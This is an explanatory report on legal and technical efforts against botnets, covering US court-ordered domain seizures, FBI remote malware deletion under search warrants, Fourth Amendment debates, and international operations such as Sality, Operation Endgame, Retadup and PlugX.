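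The seizures were also only one of several problems for the operators. FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* (2026) describes how the network company Lumen had stopped carrying traffic to more than 550 of Aisuru and KimWolf's control servers in the four months to January. Lumen did not need a warrant to do this on its own network.

KrebsOnSecurity reported that police in Ontario searched the home of KimWolf's alleged operator on the day of the seizures and arrested him in May. The US charge in *USA v Butler Redacted Affidavit of Criminal Complaint* (2026) covers the period up to April 3. If that date is right, he continued the alleged crime for two weeks after police had taken his servers and searched his home.

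### What happens to lawful users

A control server or domain name may also serve people who have nothing to do with the botnet. Microsoft's worst mistake involved No-IP, a Nevada company that provides "dynamic" domain names. Home internet addresses change from time to time, so No-IP gives each customer a fixed name that always points to the current address. The name is a subdomain, meaning a name under one of No-IP's own domains. Customers can use it to reach a home camera or game server from outside. Malware operators also liked having a name that stayed the same when an address changed. Microsoft (2014) found that two malware families, Bladabindi and Jenxcus, used No-IP for 93% of their dynamic names, and complained that the company had not done enough about it.

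Microsoft applied for an ex parte order on June 19, 2014, and got it a week later. The order gave Microsoft control of 23 of No-IP's domains. Microsoft planned to send requests for malicious subdomains to a sinkhole and answer all others normally, but its servers could not handle the volume, so the lawful subdomains stopped working too. Lubin and Marinotti quote the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, as saying that the action against an "18,000-node botnet" affected nearly five million innocent subdomains. The 18,000 is probably the number of malicious subdomains, not infected computers, since Microsoft had detected the two malware families 7.4 million times in a year. If so, the order cut off around 270 lawful subdomains for every malicious one.

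No-IP said that Microsoft had never contacted it about the problem and that it would have blocked the names if asked. Microsoft gave the domains back within days. The two companies settled in July, and Microsoft accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals.

The FBI had faced a similar problem in November 2011 with DNSChanger, and had planned for it. This malware changed a setting on victims' computers so that they used the criminals' servers to look up every website. The criminals sent people to the wrong pages and collected about $14 million in advertising fees. Around four million computers depended on these servers. If the FBI had just switched them off, victims would have been unable to find anything on the internet, including instructions for fixing their computers.

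When police in Estonia arrested the operators, a New York court ordered their servers replaced with legitimate ones run by the nonprofit Internet Systems Consortium. The order gave victims 120 days to repair their settings. That was too short, so the court extended it by four months, to July 9, 2012. Shortly before the replacement servers were shut down, about 277,000 computers were still using them, 64,000 of them in the United States.

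The arrangement protected nearly everybody from a sudden loss of service, and eight months of it cost the government only about $87,000. It worked less well as a way to get computers cleaned. Victims whose internet still worked had little reason to suspect anything was wrong, and a few hundred thousand had still not acted when the deadline passed.

### Addresses that no registry controls

All of these orders went to a company that could carry them out. Glupteba, a botnet of about a million Windows computers, could get around such orders. Google sued its operators in New York in December 2021 and got an order against its domain names and servers. But the malware contained a list of Bitcoin addresses. If a bot could not reach its usual servers, it searched the public record of Bitcoin payments for the latest one from those addresses. The operators had attached a short encrypted note to that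 payment, and the bot decrypted it to get the name of a new server.

Bitcoin's record, its blockchain, is copied on thousands of computers around the world, and no company can delete an entry. A court could order Google or Verisign to act against a domain name, but it had nobody it could order to remove the note. When Google announced the lawsuit, it warned that the operators would probably use the blockchain to recover. It later reported a 78% drop in infected machines, but by June 2022 the operators had started a new campaign.

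The botnets in the March 2026 case have changed in the same way. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* describes findings from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The latest version of KimWolf looks up its control servers in the Ethereum Name Service, a directory stored on the Ethereum blockchain. It can read the directory through any of five public services. If all five fail, it tries a server hidden behind Tor, a network that conceals a computer's location. This version was already in use in February, a month before the seizures, so the operators (or somebody who had taken over their code) had already seen the weakness. Bitsight found that by early summer Aisuru was also installing software that used the Ethereum method.

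However, the blockchain protects only the directory entry. The server that the entry points to is still a physical machine on someone's premises, and defenders can read the entry as easily as the bots can. Bitsight did so and found five server addresses. A court order can still get a server shut down in a country whose courts or hosting companies cooperate, but the operator can soon post another address. Unit 42 traced several of KimWolf's servers to a network registered in Saint Petersburg, where a US order has no force.

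### Hearings with only one side

Critics objected as soon as the Waledac order became public. One of the 277 domain names belonged to Stephen Paluck, who denied any involvement with the botnet. TheDomains' *Microsoft gets hundreds of domains shut down by a federal court* (2010), on a trade news site for domain owners and sellers, argued that Microsoft should have contacted him first. It also pointed out that owners had until March 8 to appear in a Virginia court, and that anyone who couldn't afford the trip would lose by default. A lawyer in Infopackets' *Critics Wary of Microsoft's Waledac Botnet Takedown* argued that US courts ultimately control every .com name in the world.

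Lubin and Marinotti make the fullest legal case against these orders. A temporary restraining order is supposed to preserve the status quo until a trial, but botnet cases almost never reach one, so the temporary order in effect decides the case. The judge has to weigh the harm to each side and to the public using technical evidence that nobody contests. Lubin and Marinotti take the bonds in Microsoft's cases, which ranged from $50,000 to $250,000, as a sign that judges cannot assess the risk. The largest of those bonds would come to five cents per subdomain, using the EFF's figure of five million subdomains for No-IP.

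The lack of an opponent also affects later cases. Operators who do not appear in court do not appeal, so higher courts rarely review whether trademark law allows a company to help seize servers, or how much the All Writs Act can require of a registry. Hiller, who admires Microsoft's strategy, shows how each case built on the ones before it. Judges in later cases can therefore cite a series of earlier orders that nobody contested.

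Defenders of the practice answer that a lawsuit is far more accountable than the alternatives. Hack-igations makes this argument for Waledac, where Microsoft went to a public court under its own name and posted a bond. The Conficker volunteers had taken websites offline without a judge's approval or a bond. Microsoft had also allowed for innocent owners in its complaint, and when Paluck came forward, the company bought his domain name and helped him clean his computer. In the Rustock case, the judge asked hard questions even though no defendant was present.

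Defendants in these cases rarely appear in court, but Glupteba's operators did. In 2022 the judge found that they had misled her and had tried to use the lawsuit to profit from Google. They had offered to cooperate for a million dollars each. She entered a default judgment even though they had appeared, and penalized both them and their American lawyer.

The defenders have the stronger argument about the operator, since a criminal given advance notice could move the botnet in an afternoon and defeat the order. But that doesn't justify withholding notice from the companies in between. No-IP was a business with a known address and no reason to flee, and it could have told the judge how many lawful customers it had. Lubin and Marinotti propose letting hosting companies take part in the hearing and having courts appoint independent technical experts, as the US court that supervises foreign intelligence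 surveillance can already do.

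## When may a government delete malicious code from a victim's computer?

Court orders against registries and hosting companies leave the malware on the infected computers. To stop or remove it, police have to send instructions to computers whose owners are not suspected of anything. US authorities first did this in 2011, when they told a program to stop running. Since 2021 they have repeatedly deleted code from such computers without asking the owners, under search warrants that a single judge can approve. Wilde and Landi (2024), in *Exploring Law Enforcement Hacking as a Tool Against Transnational Cyber Crime*, consider this more assertive policing good on the whole but warn that it creates new policy problems.

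### Coreflood

Coreflood recorded what people typed, including bank passwords, which its operators used to steal money. It had infected more than two million computers over nearly ten years. On April 12, 2011, the FBI seized five of its control servers and 29 domain names. But according to the Department of Justice, Coreflood kept collecting data even when no server responded. A federal court in Connecticut therefore let the government run substitute servers, which responded to each infected computer with a command that stopped the program.

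The order allowed the government to send the command only to computers in the United States. Owners could opt out, and the FBI was not to look at anything stored on their computers. The command stopped Coreflood only until the computer restarted, when Coreflood would run again, contact the substitute server and receive the same command.

According to *Declaration of Briana Neumiller* (2011), the FBI had a command that made Coreflood uninstall itself and undo some of its changes to Windows, and had tested it on the FBI's own machines. But it planned to send the command only to computers whose owners had signed a consent form. Prosecutors told the judge about the plan and argued that, with written consent, they didn't need the court's permission.

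The FBI had to find the infected computers' owners to get their consent. It gave internet providers the IP addresses of infected customers, and its field offices contacted organizations it could identify, including about 20 hospitals and health companies, three airports and a police department. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Because the program had already stopped, staff could investigate and repair the damage without also having to stop data leaks.

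Edgar (2024), in *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices*, writes that the number of infected US machines fell from almost 800,000 to under 100,000, and credits the notices that internet providers sent. But the figures come from a chart in the U.S. Government's (2011) *Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* that shows how many times a day infected computers contacted the substitute servers, not how many computers were infected. One computer could be counted several times a day if its owner kept restarting it. A computer that carried out the command and stayed on would not contact the servers again until its next restart, so the command itself may have caused some of the drop.

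The same filing also gives reason to doubt how much the notices achieved. In ten days the count fell by nearly 90% in the United States and by more than 75% abroad, where the substitute servers sent no stop command and few victims had probably heard from the FBI yet. Something else must have caused most of the drop abroad, most likely removal software. Coreflood could no longer update itself without its servers, so antivirus companies could catch up with the latest version. Microsoft had also timed an update to its own removal software for the week of the seizure.

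Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI says Coreflood botnet now a mere trickle* reported that an FBI agent later told the court the botnet had shrunk by more than 95%. The FBI had uninstalled Coreflood from 19,000 computers with written consent. Removing the rest would have required a "blanket" uninstall, which the agent said the FBI was not requesting because so little of the botnet was left.

The legal basis for the stop command was thin. Prosecutors relied on the phrase "such other action" in the wiretapping statute, which they later used against Gameover Zeus. Granick (2011) wrote in *Court Authorizes U.S. Gov't to Kill Zombies* that no reported decision had ever cited that provision. Granick asked what else the government could do under those words, and whether it should have to show at least as much evidence as it needs for a search warrant. None of the operators came to court to raise these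 questions.

### One warrant for the whole country

A search warrant was the obvious alternative, but federal magistrate judges, who handle most warrant applications, could generally approve searches only within their own judicial district. The United States has 94 districts. In 2013 the Justice Department asked for the rule to be changed, arguing that a large botnet probably has machines in every district and that coordinating 94 simultaneous warrants would be "impossible as a practical matter". Each application would have needed its own judge, and the warrants would have had to take effect together, since an operator who saw bots disappearing in one district could protect the others. Investigators also often have only an internet address, which doesn't reliably show which district a computer is in.

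The rule changed in 2016, after about three years of hearings and written comments. The new provision, Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, lets one magistrate judge approve remote searches across the country under these conditions, as the Congressional Research Service sets them out:

- The investigation must concern a violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(5), the part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that deals with damaging computers. Creating or using a botnet can fall under it.
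- The computers to be searched must be "protected computers", which covers practically anything connected to the internet, and somebody must have damaged them without authorization. Prosecutors count a malware infection as damage.
- The damaged computers must be in five or more districts. For a target in a single district, the older provisions still apply.
- The judge must sit in a district where activities related to the crime may have occurred. With a botnet, that could be almost any district.

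The change affected only where a judge's warrant is valid. Investigators still need probable cause, meaning a fair probability that they will find evidence of a crime or property used to commit one. They must normally carry out the warrant within 14 days. Judges have often let them do so at any hour, because the FBI can't control when a botnet is active.

The text of the rule lets agents "search" storage media and "seize or copy" information, but doesn't mention deleting or changing anything. To justify deletion, prosecutors treat the malware as property used in a crime, which agents may seize, and argue that deleting it is a way of seizing it.

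Officers normally hand the owner a copy of the warrant. For remote searches, they only have to make "reasonable efforts" to get a copy to the owner, by electronic or other means likely to work. The FBI has posted notices on its website and asked internet providers to tell their customers. A judge can also delay the notice, generally for up to 30 days, if immediate notice might let suspects destroy evidence or flee. An owner may therefore learn about the search weeks later, or never if the provider doesn't pass on the message.

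### From redirecting machines to deleting code

The FBI used the new rule against the Kelihos botnet in April 2017. In *Application for a Search Warrant*, FBI agent Peterson (2017) estimated under oath that the botnet had between 25,000 and 100,000 infected computers, with 5–10% of them, or 1,250 to 10,000 machines, in the United States. About nine in ten bots were on private networks, where the FBI couldn't contact them directly, but they regularly checked in with the reachable bots and accepted new peer lists from them. The FBI and its partners, the security firm CrowdStrike and Shadowserver, posed as bots and supplied lists that directed the infected computers to a sinkhole.

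*Search and Seizure Warrant* (U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska, 2017) let them send those lists, send a filter that stopped the bots from contacting the operator's relays, and record the addresses of computers that connected. They could not collect any other data or cut anyone off from the internet, and the malware stayed on the computers.

A Justice Department official insisted that the Kelihos warrant "was not a search warrant against the computers", according to CyberScoop's *DOJ moves to topple Kelihos, one of the world's largest botnets*. The distinction is slight, since the FBI did change a list stored on each computer. IBTimes UK reported that an official called the warrant a legal precaution, and Techdirt's *FBI Tries New Rule 41 Changes On For Size* (2017) concluded that the FBI wasn't sure it needed one.

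Four years later, in 2021, the FBI started deleting malicious code from victims' computers. Early that year, hackers had used previously unknown holes in Microsoft Exchange, a mail server program, to install web shells, small programs that let them control a server remotely. Microsoft blamed a group in China that it called Hafnium. Many organizations didn't install Microsoft's patch in time. The FBI got a warrant, copied the web shells on hundreds of US computers, and then sent a command through each web shell to delete it, giving the file's exact location so that nothing else would be deleted. The original holes stayed open on any server whose owner had not patched them. Edgar quotes the legal scholar James Dempsey, who said the government had "crossed a Rubicon" by deleting code from the computers of people it didn't suspect of anything, with notice only afterwards, if at all.

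In the Cyclops Blink operation of 2022, the FBI accessed the firewall devices that relayed orders to the other bots. CyberScoop's *DOJ's Sandworm operation raises questions about how far feds can go* reports that investigators first examined some infected devices in person, which showed them how to get into the rest. Investigators had permission to copy data from the malware, remove it and block remote access to the devices. Unlike the other two steps, blocking remote access changes a setting on the owner's device, so an owner who managed the firewall from another building might have noticed.

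The Qakbot operation in August 2023 was far bigger. The FBI had identified more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States. It redirected the botnet's traffic to its own servers, which sent the computers a command to download an uninstaller written by police (European police had done much the same with the Emotet malware in 2021). The FBI was therefore putting a new program on victims' computers, whereas in the Coreflood and web shell operations it had used only functions already there. The new program did nothing except remove Qakbot.

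Around the start of 2024, the FBI removed malware from the KV botnet, a network of hundreds of old Cisco and Netgear routers in American homes and small offices that no longer received security updates from their manufacturers. A Chinese state hacking group called Volt Typhoon was using the routers to hide the source of its traffic while it broke into American infrastructure. The FBI obtained four nearly identical warrants in Houston, used the botnet's own functions to find the infected routers, and sent a command that made the malware delete itself. It also took steps to keep the routers from contacting the hackers' servers again. The court let the FBI delay notifying the routers' owners for up to 60 days. In February 2024, the Justice Department announced a similar cleanup of hundreds of routers that Russian military intelligence had been using.

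The FBI went on to remove the PlugX malware from more than 4,200 US computers, in an operation announced in January 2025.

A warrant allows the FBI to send a command, but the command works only if the malware accepts it. Coreflood, the web shells and the KV botnet all ran commands that didn't come from their operators. Conficker accepted only files that its author had signed, so a warrant to delete it would have been useless without another way into the machines.

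### Is it a search or a seizure at all?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". The Supreme Court usually defines a search as an intrusion on a reasonable expectation of privacy, and a seizure as a meaningful interference with someone's possession of property. If deleting malware is neither, the Constitution doesn't require police to get a warrant.

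Zeitlin (2015), in *Botnet Takedowns and the Fourth Amendment*, argues that deleting malware from a victim's computer is often neither a search nor a seizure. Owners have no possessory interest in malware, so removing it isn't a seizure. Sending commands to an infected computer isn't a search unless the computer sends information back to the police. Accidental damage to the computer during the cleanup will rarely count as a seizure, because the police didn't intend it. Zeitlin concluded, before any of the deletions described above, that the government could go further without a warrant than it had by then.

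The first step is persuasive, because an owner usually seems to lose nothing when the government deletes a password stealer. But some owners may want to keep the malware, such as a company that needs it as evidence for a lawsuit or an insurance claim. The Coreflood order let owners keep the program if they wished.

But Zeitlin's argument covers only a deletion that returns no information and affects nothing except the malware, and few of the operations would qualify. The FBI copied the web shells before deleting them. It had permission to retrieve data from the Cyclops Blink malware, and the Kelihos sinkhole recorded the address of every computer that contacted it. Police received information each time, although it is disputed whether an internet address should count. The FBI usually wants at least a list of the machines so that it can warn the owners and check that the command worked. Blocking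 remote access to a firewall also affects more than the malware.

Mayer, in *Government Hacking*, takes the opposite view, that government hacking is always a search. In his account, a device has "logical integrity", the software barriers that keep outsiders away from its data, as well as physical integrity, and police who breach either are searching it. He rests this mainly on three decisions:

- *Katz v. United States* (1967), on a bugged telephone booth, held that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places", so it shouldn't matter whether police touch the device.
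- *Riley v. California* (2014) treated a phone as far more private than an ordinary container, because of how much it holds.
- *United States v. Warshak* (2010), an appeals court ruling, compared an email account to a hotel room. If people have a protected interest in data on a company's server, Mayer argues, they must have one in data on their own computer at home.

Mayer was writing about hacking to identify suspects, particularly visitors to the child abuse website Playpen. The FBI had taken over the site and used it to send visitors' computers a program that reported their real internet addresses. Some judges held that this wasn't a search, because people have no right to keep their internet address private. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2016) argued in a brief that merely placing government malware on a computer is a seizure and that running it is a search. On that view, the FBI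 would have needed a warrant to install its Qakbot uninstaller, however helpful it was.

Mayer's theory of police hacking fits surveillance better than cleanup. He describes police hacking as subverting a device's normal operation to extract information otherwise out of reach, but deleting malware restores normal operation and may extract very little. One could answer that the FBI still enters the computer without permission, even if a criminal made the opening, just as police who walk through a door forced by a burglar are still entering the house.

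Mayer also discusses an exception for tests that reveal only whether something illegal is present, such as a drug dog's sniff. Courts have held that these tests aren't searches. A command that only infected machines respond to similarly reveals only the infection, but having malware on your computer isn't a crime, whereas knowingly possessing illegal drugs generally is. The exception would also be too broad if it covered software. Mayer warns that the government could then send programs to huge numbers of computers and have them report back only when they found something illegal.

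CyberScoop describes a third position, from an article by April Falcon Doss that compares this kind of malware to an armed bomb on private land. Police can enter without a warrant to defuse a bomb, because people could die if they waited. That would be a good argument if a program were going to do serious harm within hours. It doesn't fit the operations so far, because the FBI prepared them carefully and had time to take them to a judge.

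Courts have hardly tested any of this. The Playpen operation led to well over 100 arrests, and defendants had reason to challenge the warrant because they wanted the evidence thrown out. Several judges found the warrant unlawful, mostly because it reached beyond the issuing judge's district, but they usually admitted the evidence because the FBI had acted in good faith. The owner of a cleaned router faces no charges, so has no evidence to suppress. To get a ruling, the owner would have to sue over the removal of something harmful, and probably couldn't show any loss.

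For now, the dispute also matters less than it might, because the FBI went to a judge before sending any commands in operations from Coreflood to the KV botnet. Mayer is right that getting a warrant takes investigators little extra work once they have analyzed a botnet. The dispute would matter a great deal if the government wanted to act within minutes, or claimed that it could clean up private computers without asking a court.

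### Whether a criminal warrant is the right instrument

Edgar thinks the operations were good but that criminal warrants were the wrong way to authorize them, and leaves open whether the warrants are constitutional. A criminal warrant exists to gather evidence against suspects, but these operations protect victims' computers, and the foreign hackers behind the malware will almost certainly never stand trial. The judge has to decide only whether there is probable cause, which is a deliberately low and non-technical standard. A magistrate judge can therefore approve a command to hundreds of thousands of machines without asking whether it could break them or will do any good.

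A warrant must also describe "particularly" what police will search. The framers of the Constitution included this requirement to ban general warrants, which let British officers search wherever they liked. In the Kelihos case, the target was any computer found in the botnet during the 14-day operation. Neither the judge nor the FBI knew in advance how many there would be, where they were or who owned them. By contrast, an affidavit that the Department of Justice published on Snake, a Russian spying program, listed the particular US computers the FBI wanted to enter.

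The worry about general warrants seems overstated for Kelihos. The list of machines was open-ended, but agents had almost no discretion because the warrant specified exactly which messages they could send and what they could record. These limits would give owners some protection even with a million machines. But this protection depends on the judge understanding the technical description well enough to know what the messages would do, and a magistrate judge normally hears only from the FBI.

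Edgar's larger fear is that if the government may delete code because somebody used it in a crime, the same reasoning could cover file-sharing programs, or encrypted messaging if Congress outlawed it. At present the rule prevents this in most cases, since it requires computer damage under section 1030(a)(5) or, under a separate provision, a computer whose location somebody has concealed by technical means. Widening the rule would take another amendment. That is a real obstacle, but Congress wouldn't have to vote for the change. The last amendment, which gave the government the power to clean up people's computers, went through the judges' advisory committee and the Supreme Court, and Congress could have blocked it but didn't have to approve it.

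Edgar would have Congress pass a law for removing malware remotely when voluntary methods have failed. It would apply only to devices hijacked from innocent owners. The operation could not interfere with the device's legitimate functions or copy any other data. Courts could get independent technical advice, as Lubin and Marinotti propose for Microsoft's cases, and could set conditions to protect privacy. Afterwards the government would have to audit the operation and tell the court whether it worked and what went wrong. The law would not cover hacking to identify suspects, as in Playpen, which Edgar would have Congress study separately.

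Most of these requirements would have been easy to meet. The web shell operation deleted one known file from each server, and the KV operation targeted hijacked routers with a command built into the malware. The Cyclops Blink operation would have had more difficulty, because blocking remote access might interfere with a legitimate function. The requirement to try voluntary methods first could also cause trouble. In the Coreflood case, notices and antivirus updates accompanied an emergency measure, but with a fast-spreading program there might be no time to find out whether they had failed. Edgar's law would need a time-limited exception for such cases.

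The audit would be the most useful addition. After the Coreflood takedown, prosecutors showed the court daily counts and explained what the counts could not measure. Judges rarely need such figures to decide whether there is probable cause, so the government has little reason to collect them when it uses a warrant. Without them, it is hard to tell whether a cleanup removed the malware permanently or the same routers were infected again a month later.

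Mayer also suggests applying the stricter "super-warrant" rules that already govern wiretaps. Among other things, investigators would have to explain why less intrusive methods had failed or would be likely to fail. Courts could start requiring super-warrants without waiting for Congress. But the rules are meant to limit how much police overhear, and they don't address the main risk of a cleanup, that the command damages the machine. Shoba Pillay, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told CyberScoop that the harder question was whether the government could be sure its actions were controlled and did not otherwise affect each computer. Under Edgar's outline, experts would examine that risk beforehand, but the outline doesn't cover who pays if they get it wrong.

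## How do countries act together, and where does cooperation stop?

A US judge can approve commands to infected computers anywhere in the United States, but most of a botnet's machines are usually in other countries. Only 5–10% of the Kelihos bots, for example, were in the US. To reach machines or suspects abroad, investigators need foreign governments to act for them or let them act. Countries that trust each other have become fairly good at working together to take down servers and domain names. They have agreed on much less about deleting programs from one another's computers, and a suspect whose own government won't cooperate is mostly safe from arrest while at home.

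### Treaties and formal requests

The main treaty is the Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries, opened for signature in Budapest in 2001. According to the Council of Europe's *Milestones*, 82 countries have joined, including the United States in 2006. Each member must criminalize breaking into computers and damaging data, and must give its police certain powers, including the power to remove data from a computer they have lawfully searched, but only on its own territory. Article 32 lets police look at data on computers abroad if it is public or if somebody with the legal right to disclose it agrees to share it, but doesn't mention deleting data.

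For most other things, police have to send a request for mutual legal assistance (MLA). If German investigators want data from a server in Brazil, a German prosecutor writes a formal request and has it translated. A central office, usually in the justice ministry, sends it to the equivalent office in Brazil. Officials there check it against Brazilian law, and a local judge or prosecutor orders the company to hand over the data, which is sent back through the same offices. The Council of Europe's *T-CY assessment report* (2014) found that replies took 6 to 24 months, according to *Cybercrime and Mutual Legal Assistance*, a summary by the law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis. By comparison, Microsoft had worried that Waledac's operators would move their botnet within hours.

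The Budapest Convention has a partial remedy for this. Every member keeps a contact point open around the clock and can ask another member to preserve data for at least 60 days while the full request is on its way. Preservation keeps evidence from disappearing, but it doesn't stop a server from sending commands.

Two newer sets of rules let investigators skip some of the steps. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* would let police ask foreign domain registrars and service providers directly for customer details, and would speed up help in emergencies. Fifty-two countries have signed it, but only four of the five needed for it to take effect have ratified it. Under European Union rules in effect since August 18, 2026, authorities in one EU country can send orders for data directly to companies in another, according to the Center for Cybersecurity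 Policy and Law. Companies have ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency, according to DCU Business School's *The e-Evidence Package*.

Both reforms are about obtaining evidence. An eight-hour deadline helps investigators find out who rented a server, but they still need the local authorities or the hosting company to switch it off.

### Who did what against Sality

Much of the practical coordination in Europe goes through two EU agencies. Europol collects and analyzes police intelligence and gets investigators from different countries to work on the same targets, but it can't make arrests. Eurojust does similar work for prosecutors and judges. It helps them schedule searches for the same day and set up joint investigation teams, whose members can share evidence without a formal request for each item. Both agencies took part in the operation against Sality on August 31, 2026.

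Sality began in 2003 as a virus that attached itself to program files and spread when people copied them. It later became two peer-to-peer botnets, because versions 3 and 4 used incompatible protocols and different cryptographic keys. For the last eight years the operator mostly used it to install EggJagger, a program that detects when a user copies a cryptocurrency address and replaces it with the operator's own. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) estimates that EggJagger stole cryptocurrency worth at least $150,000. If the operator kept all of it, it would have been worth about $1.35 million at its peak in January 2025, which CrowdStrike considers enough to support one criminal with low costs.

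Some of Sality's bots, called super peers, were reachable from the open internet and passed files and orders to the others. Every 40 minutes, each bot checked the super peers on its list, raising the reputation of those that responded and eventually deleting those that didn't. But as in other peer-to-peer botnets, bots could not distinguish a defender's machine from an infected one. CrowdStrike used the checks to make bots drop the real super peers, and replaced them with its own machines, called sinkholes. Because the sinkholes responded reliably, the reputation system would not have removed them.

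CrowdStrike dealt with the super peers first. Most of the other bots were behind firewalls or home routers, so CrowdStrike could empty their peer lists only after they contacted a sinkhole during their regular checks. The operator could not easily repair the protocol because Sality infected other program files, and a new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files. As a result, weaknesses from 20 years earlier remained.

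The governments mainly targeted the domains from which bots downloaded new malware. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that American investigators seized domains in the United States, while Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against domains hosted in Europe. Without these actions, a bot that already had a list of download addresses could have kept using it while the sinkhole was taking effect. Shadowserver is passing the addresses of infected machines to internet providers and national response teams, which can warn the owners.

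Europol had been helping countries find and remove Sality's servers since 2017, and the partners held weekly calls in the last weeks before the operation, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). All four countries belong to the Budapest Convention. The effort still took nine years, though much of that may have been technical work. The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* reported that a CrowdStrike researcher told Reuters it was the most complex botnet takeover the company had done.

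The operation changed peer lists on computers around the world, but only four countries are named as participants. Neither CrowdStrike nor the Justice Department has explained what legal authority covered the computers in other countries. No government seems to have complained, perhaps because changing a peer list is a small change that a computer's owner would hardly notice.

The operation also left the malware in place. Like Conficker, Sality accepted only signed programs, so defenders couldn't use it to send out a removal tool. This matters more than for most sinkholed botnets because EggJagger works without commands. CrowdStrike warns that malware already on the machines remains active, so payments can presumably still go to the operator until owners clean their computers.

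### Why reports give Sality three different sizes

Reports of the takedown put Sality's size at 15,000, one million or 11 million. About 15,000 infected machines were still connected when the operation began. Europol's figure of one million is the most machines the operator could use at the botnet's peak. The 11 million are internet addresses that investigators have linked to Sality over the years.

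Counting internet addresses is a poor way to count infected computers. Many internet providers give a home connection a new address from time to time, so a single infected laptop whose address changed every week would account for 208 addresses in four years. The count can also be too low, since all the computers in an office may share one address. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, reported the addresses as "more than 11 million devices", which makes the botnet look over 700 times as big as the one that defenders disconnected.

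The most useful figure for judging the operation is 15,000, because most of the decline from a million happened before the operation. That earlier decline was probably because people replaced old computers and antivirus programs had long recognized Sality.

### Operation Endgame

The operation against Sality was a single action after years of preparation. Operation Endgame, which European and American police started in 2024, is a series of actions against the suppliers of ransomware gangs. A gang often pays somebody else to get it into a company's network, and that person may have rented malware from another supplier. Stopping one supplier can therefore affect many gangs at once.

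Four of its larger actions had these results:

| Date | Main targets | Servers | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, Pikabot, Smokeloader, Bumblebee, Trickbot | over 100 | over 2,000 |
| May 2025 | DanaBot, Qakbot, Bumblebee, Trickbot | about 300 | about 650 |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | 20 |
| November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader, StealC | 235 | 257 |

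Nine countries took part in the latest action, including Moldova, Canada and the United States. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) reports that police also cleaned 681 websites that hackers had used to spread Gootloader. The US Justice Department counted only a little over 100 cleaned servers, possibly because many websites can share a server. Police also found stolen passwords belonging to 6.4 million people, who can now check whether they are affected.

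Several of Endgame's targets have been hit more than once. Microsoft had gone to court against Trickbot in 2020, and the FBI had removed Qakbot from victims' computers in 2023. Police seized StealC servers in June 2026 and found another 102 to take down in November. The people running Endgame never expected one strike to be enough. They come back when a supplier rebuilds, and between strikes they go after its customers. They have also posted videos online telling suspects that police know who they are.

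A long-running campaign like Endgame needs far more from its members than a single operation does. More than 30 public agencies and private companies have worked on it. They have to agree on targets, keep them secret and be ready on the same day, year after year. The Conficker volunteers struggled to keep up their effort for even one year, but Endgame relies on paid staff and permanent agencies.

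### Retadup and PlugX

In March 2019, researchers at the antivirus company Avast found a flaw in Retadup, a worm that used its victims' computers to generate cryptocurrency. Anyone who controlled its command server could make the worm delete itself. Most of the servers were in France, so Avast contacted the cybercrime unit of the French gendarmerie, a national police force. A prosecutor approved the plan, and on July 2 the police replaced the main server with one that made the worm delete itself on every infected machine that connected. By late August the server had cleaned about 850,000 machines.

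Very few of those machines were in France. More than 300,000 were in Peru, and most of the others were elsewhere in Latin America. The FBI knew of the operation because it took down the US part of the network. Neither Avast nor the gendarmerie reported asking Peru or any other government for permission to delete the worm from computers in its territory, and the computers' owners learned of the deletion afterwards, if at all.

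The best legal argument for the French police is that they never broke into anything. They took over a server in France under French law, and infected computers contacted it on their own. But the police chose a reply that would delete files in Peru. That September, two months after the cleanup, France's defense ministry published its view that another state can breach French sovereignty by entering French computer systems without permission or by causing effects on French territory by digital means. If Peru held the same view, the cleanup, though welcome, could also have been a breach.

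Not every country accepts such a strict rule. The British government has argued that no separate rule of sovereignty forbids cyber operations below the level of unlawful intervention. On that view, the Retadup operation would be easier to defend. No international court has decided between these positions, and a government has little reason to sue over an operation that removed a worm from its citizens' computers.

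The French authorities took a different approach with PlugX, a family of spying programs. Around 2020, a hacking group that the US says worked for the Chinese government released a version that copied itself through USB drives. The operators later abandoned it, but it kept spreading and trying to contact a fixed internet address. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia got control of that address for $7. Anyone else could have done the same first and taken over the worm. Between 90,000 and 100,000 internet addresses contacted it every day, and about 2.5 million did so over six months, from around 170 countries.

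PlugX had a built-in command for deleting itself, so Sekoia could have tried to clean every infected machine at once. It decided the legal risks were too great and offered to clean them country by country instead. A national response team or police force could ask for the list of infected addresses in its country, choose which networks to clean, and have the command sent only to those. In July 2024 the Paris prosecutor's office and the gendarmerie started a cleanup on this model, and Europol helped bring in other countries. French prosecutors estimated there were about 3,000 victims in France.

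Sekoia later reported that 34 countries had asked for their data, 22 had shown interest in a cleanup and 10 had gone through with one. In those 10 countries, Sekoia sent the cleanup to 5,539 addresses. The FBI used the French access to clean 4,258 computers in the United States, under nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025. Sekoia's totals don't distinguish between governments that refused and those that never answered, but well over 100 countries with infected addresses didn't ask for the data.

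Together, the French-led and American cleanups of PlugX covered about 9,800 machines or addresses, around a tenth of the number that contacted Sekoia's server on an average day. The comparison is rough because the total mixes addresses and computers. The French police had cleaned 850,000 computers of Retadup without waiting for other governments to agree, but they cleaned only a few thousand of PlugX when they did wait. PlugX was also harder to remove for good, since an infected USB drive could bring it back.

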